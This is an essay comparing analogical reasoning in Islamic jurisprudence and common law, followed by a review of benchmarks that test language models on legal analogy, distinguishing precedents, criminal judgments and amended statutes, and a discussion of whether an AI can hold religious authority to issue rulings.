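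An analogy may also apply to a case but give a bad result. Shaleh, in *Ibn Taymiyya's Concept of Istihsan*, describes istihsan, or juristic preference, as a way of finding the law when qiyas, or analogy, would give too strict a ruling. Analogy with other sales would forbid a customer to order shoes from a cobbler, because nobody may sell a thing that does not yet exist. Hanafi jurists allowed such orders because people everywhere relied on them. Al-Shafi'i objected that a jurist who departs from analogy because another result seems better is making law instead of finding it. Hanafis replied that istihsan must rest on something firmer than taste, such as a text, an established practice or a less obvious but stronger analogy.

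Public interest (maslaha) can support a ruling when there is no suitable known case. The interest must be genuine and general, and must not conflict with an established principle. Al-Ghazali imagined an enemy army advancing behind Muslim captives. Shooting would kill the captives, but holding back would let the enemy destroy the whole community. He allowed shooting because the interest was vital, certain and general. He did not allow the passengers of a sinking boat to throw one passenger overboard, because that would save only the people on the boat, not the whole community. Al-Tufi, a Hanbali who died in 1316, let public interest override even religious texts in worldly matters, but few classical jurists followed him.

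A jurist can also rely on necessity (darura), which temporarily permits what is otherwise forbidden. The Quran forbids consuming blood, and jurists debated whether a transfusion counts. From 1959 the grand muftis of Egypt and Tunisia permitted transfusions on grounds of necessity, as Ahmad (2026) recounts in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*. Necessity makes a transfusion lawful even if it counts as consuming blood.

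### The Zahiri objection

The Zahiris, whose best-known writer is Ibn Hazm of Cordoba (d. 1064), rejected qiyas altogether. Ibn Hazm accepted that a divine law had a reason only if a text gave one. He argued that looking for other reasons was presumptuous because the Quran says that God is not to be questioned about His acts. Critics of qiyas also argued that if the new case is the same as the known one, the existing ruling already covers it and analogy adds nothing. If the two differ, nobody can know that God meant the ruling to apply to both.

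Jurists who reject qiyas can still answer new cases. *Masālik al-ʿIllah in the Convention of Qiyās* (Chellan, 2019) describes an early view that a case the texts do not mention needs no religious ruling. This view relied on a hadith that God kept silent about some things out of compassion, not forgetfulness. In practice, it means that whatever the texts do not forbid is permitted. Zahiris therefore confined the ban on unequal exchange to the six goods named in a separate hadith, and did not have to decide whether the reason for the ban was edibility or weight. The long dispute over those goods gives their position some support, because skilled jurists looked for the reason behind one short text and reached incompatible answers, and it is hard to see what further evidence could have settled it.

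The Zahiri rejection of qiyas (analogy) is less attractive when the reason for a text seems obvious. The Quran tells people not to say "fie" to their parents, and hardly anyone doubts that hitting them is forbidden too. The Hanafi jurist Sarakhsi thought the prohibition on hitting followed from the language alone. Al-Ghazali considered it qiyas, because the word "fie" does not mean hitting. A king, for example, could order his guards to execute his father without saying "fie". Ibn Hazm agreed that hitting parents was wrong, but derived this from other verses that command kindness to them. His method works if such a text exists, but defenders of qiyas answer that a finite number of texts cannot cover an endless number of new cases.

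### The telegraph and the new moon

Islamic months traditionally begin when someone sees the new crescent moon, so the start of the Ramadan fast depends on testimony. The telegraph allowed news of a sighting to reach another city almost at once. Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, who headed the sharia court in Alexandria and later became Mufti of Egypt, wrote a treatise on whether telegraphed reports count as evidence. Fazal explains in *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* that these reports were difficult to assess because the legal tradition gave priority to oral testimony and transmission in person.

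A judge can question a witness who appears in court and ask others about that person's character. A telegram passes through clerks whom the recipient never meets, and it looks the same whoever sent it. A telegram from a known official may be enough if the aim is only to make it probable that someone saw the moon, but not if witnesses must appear so that a judge can examine them.

The more lenient view had some support in older law. Ibn 'Abidin, who died in 1836, had held that villagers should begin the fast when they heard the nearby city's cannon, even though a cannon, like a telegraph, is not a witness. In 1911 Jamal al-Din al-Qasimi, a scholar in Damascus, published a book arguing that Muslims should act on telegraphed reports.

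DNA tests later raised a similar question about paternity, which Islamic law traditionally establishes by marriage, acknowledgement or witnesses. In 2002 a council of the Muslim World League accepted that the tests give certain or nearly certain results, but it wanted them to support the traditional methods rather than replace them.

Jurists also need to understand how a device works. Fazal describes a South Asian Hanafi mufti who first held that using a loudspeaker invalidated communal prayer, and later allowed loudspeakers but still discouraged them. The ruling depended heavily on whether worshippers were hearing the imam's own voice or a copy of it, which is partly an engineering question. Medical cases have made jurists rely even more on outside experts.

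### Brain death

Classical jurists recognised death by the end of breathing and heartbeat. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed neurological criteria, under which a patient whose brain has irreversibly stopped working is dead even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Organ transplants make it urgent to decide whether such a patient is dead, because removing a heart to save someone else would kill a donor who was still alive.

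Ahmad describes three positions on brain death among Muslim scholars. Some accept it as death because they believe the person is gone and the ventilator is only maintaining a body. The Islamic Organisation of Medical Sciences and the Islamic Fiqh Academy issued resolutions broadly supporting this view in the 1980s. The Fiqh Council of North America reached a similar conclusion in 2018, provided that doctors follow certain safeguards. Opponents, including many Deobandi and Barelvi scholars in South Asia, hold that a body with a beating heart is alive, so switching off the ventilator kills the patient. A third group declines to rule, citing the Quran's warning that people have little knowledge of the soul.

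All sides can agree that death is the departure of the soul, but they disagree about why the classical jurists looked for breath and heartbeat. If these were only signs of the soul's presence, a ventilator can keep them going after the soul has departed. If the heartbeat is itself part of being alive, a patient whose heart is beating is still alive, even on a ventilator. This dispute is close to what jurists call *tahqiq al-manat*, verifying that an agreed 'illa is present in a particular case.

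The maxim that doubt does not remove certainty favours the opponents. The patient was certainly alive before the injury, so he or she is presumed alive until equally strong evidence shows otherwise. Supporters can answer that a careful diagnosis is such evidence. Saudi Arabia requires a recording of the brain's electrical activity in addition to the usual clinical examination, which partly meets the objection. Supporters of transplantation have also appealed to necessity, but necessity relaxes a rule only as far as the need requires, so it is a weak basis for a routine practice.

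### Ratio decidendi and distinguishing

Common-law judges reason from earlier judgments instead of revealed texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a precedent binds later courts even if they think it wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. The binding part is the *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on a point of law that decides the case. Judges rarely label it, so later lawyers have to extract it and decide how general it is.

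In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with it. One could describe the bottle as a drink, an article for human use, or anything that may injure people if carelessly made. Within a few years, judges had applied the case to a rash caused by chemicals in new underwear, which a ruling about drinks would not have covered.

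Even when the ratio is clear, a later court may decline to apply it by distinguishing the earlier case. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives a trust painting to a friend, who accepts it in good faith. A court orders the friend to return it because she received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying. In a later case, the recipient has also relied on the gift, for example by using it as security for a loan. Every condition of the earlier ratio is met, but the court may rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her detriment can keep it. The new ruling must keep the earlier conditions, add at least one, and still give the same result on the earlier facts. Lower courts may distinguish higher courts' decisions in this way, although they cannot overrule them.

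When a case falls outside the ratio, a lawyer may still cite the precedent as an analogy if the two cases are similar enough, but an analogy can only persuade the court, not bind it. *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (Lamond, 2006) adds that an earlier case carries no weight as an analogy if the court finds its rationale unconvincing.

### From the mail coach to the motor car

The law on dangerous products shows how far these techniques can move a rule. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), Wright had agreed with the Postmaster General to supply mail coaches and keep them in repair. One of them broke down and injured its driver, Winterbottom. An English court held that Winterbottom could not sue Wright because they had no contract with each other. The judges feared that if he could, every passer-by hurt by an overturned coach could sue too.

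Ten years later, New York's highest court decided *Thomas v Winchester*. A dealer had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. The jar passed through other sellers before its contents made Mrs Thomas gravely ill. She had no contract with the dealer either, but she won. The court distinguished the coach case, reasoning that a mislabelled poison puts human life in imminent danger.

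Judges then had to decide what else was imminently dangerous. In New York they excluded a flawed wheel for a circular saw in 1870 and, in 1873, a steam boiler that had exploded. They included a ninety-foot scaffold in 1882 and a large coffee urn in 1909. It is hard to see why they treated a coffee urn as more dangerous than a steam boiler.

In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the wooden spokes of a car wheel crumbled and the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer rather than from Buick, was hurt. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, treated poison as one example of a wider principle: if a thing is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without further tests, the maker owes those people a duty of care. In dissent, Chief Judge Willard Bartlett saw the poison case as a narrow exception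 to *Winterbottom* and pointed out that the car had been going only eight miles an hour, a speed at which a bad wheel is no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage.

Cardozo and Bartlett interpreted the same precedents differently. Cardozo reasoned that manufacturers had been held liable because the danger was foreseeable, so they should also be liable in other cases where danger was foreseeable. Bartlett thought the rule was that liability required a contract, and that judges should not expand an exception until it replaced the rule. American courts gradually adopted Cardozo's view.

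### Vehicles in the park

Statutes also leave cases open, although their wording is fixed. In 1958 the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are less clear. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) Hart called this the open texture of rules and argued that better drafting cannot remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also incomplete. When they banned vehicles, they wanted a quiet park and were thinking of cars and buses. They never considered a toy car with an electric motor, so they never decided whether to give up some quiet so that children could enjoy one. A judge ruling on the toy car must make that choice.

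Lon Fuller of Harvard replied that words do not give a rule a clear core, even in cases that seem easy. If local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in a park as a war memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but a rule against vehicles in the park was probably not meant to keep it out. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off sitting upright while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule's words cover only the first man, but its purpose, presumably to stop people using the station as lodgings, applies better to the second.

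Fuller's examples show that purpose matters even when the words seem clear, and Hart later accepted that courts have more to work with than ordinary meaning. But a rule's purpose is often as open to interpretation as its words. The park rule might exist for quiet, safety or clean air, and an electric bicycle is quiet and clean but can still hit someone. Officials who look to the purpose every time also lose one benefit of a rule, that people can know in advance what it requires. Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists gave a similar reason for attaching the fasting concession to travel instead of hardship.

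### Right answers and fresh choices

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have to make new law when no existing rule settles a case. One of his main examples was *Riggs v Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of his property but who seemed likely to change it. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let Palmer inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin took this to show that law includes principles as well as rules. He argued that a judge should look for the principles that best fit and justify past decisions as a whole, and apply them to the new case. He thought this would nearly always favour one answer, even if lawyers kept disagreeing about which.

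Disagreement alone does not prove Dworkin wrong, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. A more serious difficulty is that two sets of principles may fit past decisions equally well, so judges must choose between them on moral grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the legal reasons on each side may sometimes be equal or impossible to rank, in which case either decision would be permissible. Dworkin thought ties would be rare in a developed legal system, but he had no test that could show this to a judge who disagreed.

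Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin are more sceptical, arguing in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008) that analogy is not a distinct kind of reasoning. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a judge needs some principle to pick out the similarities that matter. That principle then decides the case, and the comparison adds nothing. A judge who has no such principle is relying only on intuition. Describing the decision as an analogy therefore hides the fact that the judge has made a new choice. In their view, precedents constrain later judges only by laying down rules, and a judge who distinguishes a precedent is amending its rule.

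*MacPherson* seems to support Alexander and Sherwin, because once Cardozo had stated the principle of foreseeable danger, it settled the case. Yet he found the principle by comparing poisons, scaffolds and urns. Alexander and Sherwin can accept that comparison helps judges discover principles while denying that it justifies them. Their account of distinguishing is easier to challenge. Lower courts may distinguish rulings they have no power to change, and common lawyers do not usually think the law was different before a court drew the distinction. Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, rejects rule-based theories of precedent as untenable.

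### The reason model of precedent

In 2011 the philosopher John Horty published a formal account of how a precedent can bind without laying down a fixed rule. It works as follows:

1. Describe each case by its factors, each of which favours one side.
2. Identify the winner's factors that the court gave as its reason.
3. Treat that reason as stronger than any combination of the loser's factors that were present.
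4. Allow a later court any decision that does not contradict the rankings from earlier cases.

In the case of the painting, two factors favoured the beneficiary: the transfer was a breach of trust, and the friend had not paid. Two favoured the friend, who acted in good faith and received the painting from a trustee with the legal power to transfer it. The court ruled for the beneficiary because of the breach and the lack of payment. Its decision therefore establishes that

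{breach, no payment} > {good faith, legal power}

and that the same reason also outweighs good faith alone or legal power alone.

In a later case, a trustee wrongly gives a car to someone who acted in good faith but did not pay, and nothing else favours either side. The court could rule for the recipient only by ranking good faith above the breach and the lack of payment together. The court in the precedent ranked them the other way round, so the later court must rule for the beneficiary.

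Another case has the same facts as the painting case, except that the recipient also relied on the gift. The precedent contains no ranking for reliance, so the court may decide whether it outweighs breach and lack of payment. The court cannot rule for the recipient on the recipient's good faith alone, since the first court already rejected that reason. Either decision adds a new ranking that constrains the next court.

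Horty proved that his requirement is equivalent to an older account of distinguishing, in which a later court may narrow an earlier rule as long as every past case keeps its result. The model explains how a court can be bound and still have a choice, but it does not specify which factors to use. A lawyer can nearly always find a new feature, such as the fact that the trust property is land and not a painting, and present it as a factor for the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing a related view, replies that a difference counts only if it really strengthens the case against the earlier result. The fact that the property is land would not count if it raised no special considerations. Judges still have to decide whether it does, and Alexander doubts that they can generally make such comparisons.

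### Killers who inherit

Muslim jurists faced the problem in *Riggs v Palmer* many centuries earlier. Under a hadith, a killer does not inherit from the victim. The hadith does not mention wills, but Kamali and al-Haj give extending it to bequests as an example of qiyas. The New York court had no such text and relied on a general principle, but it reached the same result for much the same reason.

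In both traditions, how far a rule reaches depends on the reason for it, and competent jurists can disagree about that reason. If the aim is to stop people from profiting by murder, disinheriting someone who killed by accident does little to serve it. Malikis let an accidental killer inherit from the victim's estate, but not share in the compensation paid for the death. Shafi'is exclude every killer, because the hadith makes no exception for accidents. Two judges dissented in *Riggs* because the legislature had set out the ways a will could be revoked, murder was not among them, and they thought a court should not add one.

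## How language models perform at legal analogy

Jurists extend a rule by finding the reason behind it, which a list of past decisions often leaves out. This suggests an argument for expecting language models to fail on newly arising cases:

1. Jurists reach new cases through the reason for an existing rule.
2. Language models learn patterns in text.
3. Where the texts are silent, patterns do not supply the reason.
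4. So models fail on new cases where jurists succeed.

Premise 1 describes qiyas well, but jurists also rely on necessity, custom and public interest, and many never derive a ruling. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) sets out Zuhayli's six ranks of jurist. A first-rank jurist founds a school and its method, and a third-rank jurist extends the school's reasoning to questions it has not addressed. A fifth-rank jurist applies the school's existing rulings without developing new analogies. A model that falls well short of the third rank could still match the fifth.

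Premise 2 is true, at least of the first stage of training, but the training texts include centuries of jurists giving reasons and attacking each other's reasons. A model that learns patterns in these texts may learn how jurists argue as well as what they concluded. Omran and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They reviewed other researchers' tests and concluded that models handle deduction from explicit and often-quoted verses fairly well, but are less reliable at analogies that depend on identifying the 'illa, the reason for a ruling. They may be right that a model's output is a statistical reproduction of reasoning, but how a system computes its answers does not determine which answers it gets right.

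Premise 3 is ambiguous because texts can omit a case or the reason behind a rule. No classical text mentions milk banks, but many discuss why nursing creates kinship, so a model could find the reason in its training data. The premise is more plausible when the reason is unwritten or the written reasons conflict. But jurists also have trouble with such cases, as the dispute over weight and edibility showed.

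The conclusion also assumes that jurists succeed. They reached incompatible answers on brain death, so success can't simply mean finding the correct one. It might mean giving a ruling that other competent jurists recognise as properly argued, even if they disagree with it. One could hold a model to the same standard.

### Naming reasons and listing conditions

IslamicLegalBench, whose false-premise questions came up earlier, is the most direct test of models on Islamic legal reasoning. Elmahjub and colleagues drew its 718 questions from 38 legal texts written over some 1,200 years. The texts come from the four main Sunni schools, two Shi'i schools and the Zahiris. Nine models answered in English without a search engine. For most tasks beyond simple recall, the prompt named the book, author and page but did not include the page's text. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers against reference answers.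 On a sample of 140, its grades agreed with those of two human experts with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

An expert in Islamic law rated how hard each task would be for a human scholar. The expert considered listing the exact conditions for a valid contract moderately difficult and naming the 'illa highly difficult, but the models did better at naming the 'illa. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers without and with worked examples in the prompt.

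| Model | Naming the 'illa | Listing conditions | Applying a principle to new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 / 78 | 44 / 47 | 75 / 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78 / 75 | 56 / 38 | 83 / 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 / 71 | 44 / 35 | 50 / 50 |
| Grok-4 | 78 / 75 | 53 / 32 | 33 / 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65 / 76 | 26 / 21 | 42 / 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 / 35 | 3 / 9 | 33 / 50 |

All nine models were better at naming the 'illa (the reason behind a ruling) than at listing conditions, with or without examples. They often gave the reason but got the text wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, which implies that models will repeat what the texts contain and struggle with the reasons.

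The comparison is slightly flawed because the percentages for questions about conditions seem to include six questions with false premises. The benchmark contains 28 ordinary questions about conditions, but the percentages fit a total of 34. The gap remains without those six. With worked examples, GPT-5 got 16 of the 34 right. Even if all 16 were among the 28 ordinary questions, its score on those would be 57%, still well below its 78% on the 'illa.

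Elmahjub and colleagues attribute the gap to the different knowledge each task requires. A model can discuss general principles, such as avoiding uncertainty in a sale, without knowing what a particular book requires. When asked for an exact list, it makes up plausible items in place of those it doesn't know. The researchers think the higher scores on reasons come partly from answers that only appear competent.

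For their main example, researchers used al-Quduri's eleventh-century Hanafi handbook. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a salam contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. Claude included the conditions that the goods be available and that the contract name the place of delivery, neither of which is in the reference answer. When asked about the same book's ban on selling one debt for another, Claude gave four reasons, including uncertainty and the risk of usury, and received full marks.

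The two tasks were not graded equally strictly, however, because an extra condition counted as a fabrication, while extra reasons did not count against the answer about debts. Hanafi jurists commonly require the contract to name the place of delivery when goods are costly to transport, so one of the two conditions Claude was marked as inventing may be a real one that the reference answer omits. A model could also often earn credit by naming uncertainty and usury without knowing the rule, because they explain so many rules of Islamic commercial law.

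The benchmark also defines the 'illa loosely, as the effective cause "or wisdom" behind a ruling, whereas jurists distinguish the 'illa from a rule's purpose, such as preventing usury. GPT-5's score of 83% therefore shows that it can usually state a rationale that jurists have already recorded. This counts against the claim that models can't supply reasons at all, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they can supply reasons that nobody has written down.

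All nine models are from 2025 or earlier and have been superseded. More recently, in *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on the Quran, hadith and jurisprudence. Gemini 3 Flash, since superseded, came first with an average of 93.8%. GPT-5 scored 89.9%, compared with at most 68% on IslamicLegalBench. Recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing every element of it unaided, but a score near 90% still makes it hard to accept the suggestion by Elmahjub and colleagues that Islamic legal content is largely absent from the training data. The *IslamicMMLU* questions test knowledge of existing rulings, so they can't show whether newer models are better at analogy.

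### Twelve questions about new facts

The task in the table's last column, applying a classical principle to facts that the classical texts do not mention, is the closest to a newly arising case. It has only 12 questions, so a single answer moves a score by 8 percentage points. Without worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got ten right and Grok-4 got four. With examples, eight of the nine models got six or seven right, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model that did much worse on every other task in the table. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's score of ten is about 55% to 95%. These scores are too imprecise to rank the models or show whether worked examples help.

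The questions may also be less new than their label suggests. In the question that Elmahjub and colleagues print, someone sells a particular car that they plan to buy from a dealership next week. The prompt includes the principle to apply, the ban on selling what one does not possess. The reference answer is that the sale is invalid because the seller does not yet own the car and may be unable to deliver it.

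A well-known hadith describes nearly the same situation. Hakim ibn Hizam asked the Prophet about customers who wanted goods he would have to buy in the market, and the Prophet told him not to sell what he did not have. Replacing those goods with a car is only covariate shift, because the input changes but the correct answer does not. It also falls outside the jurists' definition of qiyas (legal analogy), since a text already covers the case and the model only has to check that an agreed condition is present.

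The question would be harder if the seller held a binding right to buy the car at a fixed price. The seller still wouldn't own the car, but delivery would be nearly certain. The sale would be invalid if the reason for the ban is lack of ownership, but it might be valid if the reason is uncertainty about delivery. The original question can't distinguish between these reasons because both give the same answer. This is another example of underspecification, and a test of analogy needs cases in which the candidate reasons lead to different answers.

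Such cases are difficult to mark because competent jurists may disagree about them too. A marker could instead give credit for identifying both reasons and explaining how the ruling depends on them. A newer Arabic test, presented in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer in its stated aims. It has 3,465 questions written by experts, including 1,013 in an advanced tier that covers deriving rulings for new cases, weighing conflicting views and analysing arguments. The tier's overall score would therefore not isolate performance on new cases. The questions come from 35 recognised works, which may already answer a case that is new to a student.

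### Judging whether a difference matters

A common-law judge who distinguishes a precedent has to show that the difference between the two cases matters. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into three tasks. A computer program generated disputes over trade secrets, each a list of four factors that favour one side or the other. The language models received these disputes and a chart linking factors to broader concerns, such as whether the owner of the secret tried to protect it.

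The first task was to list the differences that could make the precedent a poor guide. The second was to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise a given difference and whether the opponent could downplay it. Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent had taken security measures and the current plaintiff had not. The opponent can downplay this if the current plaintiff had a confidentiality agreement, which also shows an effort to protect the secret. If nothing in the current case shows such an effort, the lawyer can emphasise the difference. The full rules also distinguish strong from weak links between factors and concerns, so a strong factor on the other side can cancel the support of a factor with only a weak link.

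The third task was to list every significant difference, meaning any difference that a lawyer could emphasise and the opponent could not downplay. There were 253 examples of each task. All the models scored 100% on the first task. On the second, the five models trained to reason step by step scored between 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (GPT-5). On the third, they scored between 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 34% (the reasoning version of Qwen3).

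Part of this fall comes from the scoring. An answer to the third task was correct only if it contained exactly the right set of differences, so one mistake made it wrong. In the example that Zhang and colleagues analyse in detail, the two cases differ in four relevant ways. A model that judges each difference correctly with probability p, independently of the others, gets all four right with probability p⁴:

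| Model | Second task | Expected on third task (p⁴) | Actual on third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 72% | at most 34% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 79% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 18% | 11% |

This estimate is rough because the number of differences varies between examples. It suggests that accumulated errors could explain most of the drop for Qwen3 but not for GPT-5, which evidently had some further trouble carrying out the whole procedure.

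Zhang and colleagues stress that models reasoned at greater length before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 produced an average of 4,456 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning before a wrong answer and 3,081 before a right one. But harder examples probably cause both longer reasoning and more errors, so this does not show that the reasoning did harm. A comparison within the Qwen3 family suggests that reasoning helps. The version that does not reason before answering scored 30% on the second task and 0% on the third.

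The test measured how well models follow explicit rules, so these results don't show that models can't find the reason behind a precedent. The prompt supplied the factors, the chart and the definitions, and a short program computed every correct answer from them. A model that can write and run code might avoid most of the errors. The test also leaves out the judgment that legal philosophers argue about, whether a feature nobody has listed, such as reliance on a gift, ought to count as a factor. The models tested here, too, have been superseded.

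### Rigid and ungrounded judgments

A judge can go wrong by following the words of a rule too closely, as in Fuller's example of the memorial truck, or by departing from the law. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on concluded criminal cases from 18 countries. For each of 256 cases, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One records what the court decided, one applies the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one argues from the story of the case on unsupported legal grounds.

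The models received the evidence, the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, but not the charge or the outcome, and had to choose the charge and the sentence. Tu and colleagues classified each answer by which of the three written judgments had the closest outcome. The table gives the percentages for the 128 cases in the evaluation.

| Model | Court's judgment | Rigid judgment | Ungrounded judgment |
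|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 12 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 20 | 45 |

The three models with openly available parameters, at the bottom of the table, erred more often by straying from the letter of the law than by following it too rigidly, which might surprise someone who thinks of models as pattern-matchers. The four commercial models together missed 53 times, and 39 of those answers were closest to the rigid judgment. GPT-5.6 missed only eight times, with seven answers closest to the rigid judgment, which is too few to say much about that model.

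The classification depends only on the kind and length of the penalty, not the argument for it, so a model that imposed a heavy sentence for a bad reason could count as rigid. A model can also agree with the court and still judge badly, since courts make mistakes. Some of the agreement may come from memory, because the recordings were public and the cases had already ended. The researchers changed the names and withheld the outcomes, but a model might still recognise an unusual case.

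Still, the high scores make it hard to argue that models always apply rules mechanically. Performance also depends heavily on how a system organises the work. When Tu and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B establish each element of the offence separately before judging the case, and gave it lessons drawn from other cases, its share of answers closest to the court's rose from 55% to 85%. These models are newer than those in the other tests, though stronger ones have since appeared. The prompt included the statute and comparable precedents, so these were not newly arising cases.

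### What a mufti knows that the question leaves out

The claim that models can't reason their way to a ruling is strongest where the ruling depends on facts that aren't in any text. Omran and colleagues point out that a mufti considers the questioner's intention, local custom, the likely consequences of the ruling and whether the questioner can follow it. They quote al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist, who told muftis not to cling to the rulings in their books, but to find out what is customary in a questioner's region before ruling for someone from elsewhere. Al-Juwayni, an earlier jurist, held that even accomplished scholars of legal theory should not issue fatwas without practical experience, because they may not fully understand the case.

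This exposes another weakness in premise 1. To rule on a new case, a jurist needs to understand both the case and the reason for the old rule. A questioner could type in the missing facts, but often won't know which of them matter. Connecting the model to a library does not solve this problem and may add another. Omran and colleagues warn that a system that searches the web will tend to find the fatwa sites that publish the most, regardless of their authority.

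However, a model can ask what is customary where the questioner lives, and a mufti who answers written questions from strangers also has to rely on what they write. Researchers can measure whether models ask the right questions. They can also test another claim by Omran and colleagues, that models can't tell definitive evidence from probable evidence unless a text labels it. Omran and colleagues infer this from earlier research and from how models work, and did not test it on current models. If the problem is a lack of ability, better models may overcome it.

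### Who may give a ruling

Another objection is that a ruling needs a qualified person to answer for it, and a model is not one. This would apply even if a model's rulings were always sound. *Can Artificial Intelligence Perform Ijtihad?*, by Ahmed, Masuwd and colleagues, assesses AI systems by five criteria: knowledge of the sources, sound method, judgment of context, moral agency and answerability. It finds that current systems meet only the instrumental parts of the first two. They can retrieve sources, map disagreements and even identify analogies, but they can't form an intention that Islamic law recognises, bear religious obligations (taklif), take responsibility for harm or receive authorisation from other jurists.

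A document worded exactly like a court's judgment has no legal force if no judge issued it, however good it is. Accountability matters most when the arguments on each side are equally good. If the sources fit both a rule based on weight and a rule based on edibility, better reasoning will not settle which one people should follow. Someone has to choose, and the people affected may reasonably want to know who chose, challenge the reasons, and hold that person responsible if the choice goes badly.

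The comparison with a court is imperfect, because a fatwa does not bind the person who asked for it. Someone who may read a jurist's book and act on it could presumably do the same with a model's answer. The counterargument, based on authority, is that the book's author was a known scholar whose training and reputation others could judge. A qualified mufti could also adopt a model's draft and take responsibility for it. Ahmed and colleagues recommend an arrangement of this kind, in which software assists with sources and inferences and a human authorises the result. Its value depends on how carefully the mufti checks the draft, since a mufti who signs every draft unread is nominally accountable but does not improve the ruling.

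Religious institutions have objected that AI lacks ability and that it lacks authority, sometimes together. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta warns that AI applications can't distinguish true content from false. Better models could weaken this objection, since it concerns ability. The Indonesian organisation Nahdlatul Ulama forbids chatbots to issue fatwas because they lack a mufti's wisdom and intuition, which could be an objection about either ability or authority. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy requires qualified scholars to vet AI output on religious matters, and a more accurate model would not by itself remove that requirement.

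The objection from authority is stronger for new cases than for settled ones. A model that accurately reports an existing fatwa passes on a decision for which a jurist has already taken responsibility, but a new case has no such decision to report. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot follows this division by answering only from fatwas that scholars have verified and connecting users to a scholar when a question goes beyond them.

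## Tests in which the law changes

Amended laws help isolate why a model fails. When a model gets an entirely new case wrong, the cause could be unfamiliar facts, long reasoning or a missing rule. No legislature or jurist, for example, had published a rule on milk banks when the first one opened. An amendment changes only the rule, and the legislature publishes the new one. When Utah lowered its blood-alcohol limit, the right answer about a driver at 0.06% changed. A model that gives the same answer for dates before and after the change is ignoring either the date or the amendment.

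A model can apply the old law to a new case or the new law to an old one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives a German example of each. In February 2025 a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email, and the landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. That was true until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. In the other example, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. Police may now do this in such cases, but only since August 2017, so the order was unlawful. The language models in the study did badly on amendments made after their training cutoff. Web search did not reliably help, and it often led them to apply current law to older cases.

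### Checking answers without an answer key

Courts may take years to apply an amended statute, so a tester often has no judgments to compare a model's answers with. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, instead checks how a program's answers relate to each other. For example, nobody knows how many web pages mention bicycles, but a search for pages that mention both bicycles and licences should not find more pages than a search for bicycles alone. Similarly, if stealing goods worth more than €500 is a crime and the legislature raises the threshold to €800, the model's answer should change for a theft of goods worth €600 and stay the same for a theft of goods worth €900. The tester can check both without knowing what sentence a court would impose.

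*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this method on models that predict the outcome of a case from its facts. It divides an article of law into six parts, including the person it applies to, the forbidden act, the required state of mind and the sentence. An amendment can widen or narrow the article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Combining these possibilities gives 31 types of revision.

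The five models tested included older neural networks and large language models. Both kinds were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. Large language models adapted better only when the amendment changed the sentence.

The steadiness deserves little credit, because a model that ignored every amendment would pass all the tests in which the answer should stay the same and fail all those in which it should change. Han and colleagues also found that every model did better when a revision stated a change explicitly than when it made the same change indirectly, and they suspect that the models match keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, describes the failure as a return to outdated concepts from the training data. Both explanations may be right, since a model that misses the meaning of a revision has only the old rule to apply.

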